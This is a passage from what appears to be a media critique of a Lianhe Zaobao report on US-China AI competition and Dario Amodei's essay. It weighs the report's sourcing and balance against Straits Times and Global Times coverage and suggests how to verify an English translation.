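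The outside experts include Zhu Feida of Singapore Management University and Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Zhu said that Americans agree on staying ahead of China but disagree about how to do it and how dangerous AI is. He added that China takes the safety of its models seriously but objects when outsiders treat its AI development as a threat. This is close to the ministry's complaint about "threat narratives". Zhu may well be right, but this is one analyst's reading of Beijing's position, and it is best checked against evidence of what Chinese labs do about safety.

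The main gap is in the summary of Amodei's essay, which describes his measures against China in some detail but says very little about why he thinks AI is dangerous enough to slow down. Lim, writing about the same essay in The Straits Times, mentions "grave risks" in the opening sentence, before the geopolitical race. Someone who read only the Zaobao report could think the essay is mostly about containing China, which is how the Global Times portrayed it. Zaobao does link to an earlier article on Amodei's appeal, so it may have left his reasons to that article. The Straits Times is also an SPH Media title, so a fully independent comparison would need to use Amodei's essay itself.

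The Global Times editorial from July shows roughly what echoing Beijing would look like. It praises Xi Jinping's proposals on AI governance, describes the applause that greeted them, and quotes no critic. Zaobao's report also gives Beijing's case prominence, but it is much more useful because it shows that Americans and Chinese disagree. However, it explains one side's worries better than the other's.

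Anyone who wants to quote the report in English should first search ThinkChina for the report's Chinese headline. If there is a translation, they should check the words "Chinese official media" and "scholars interviewed" in it.
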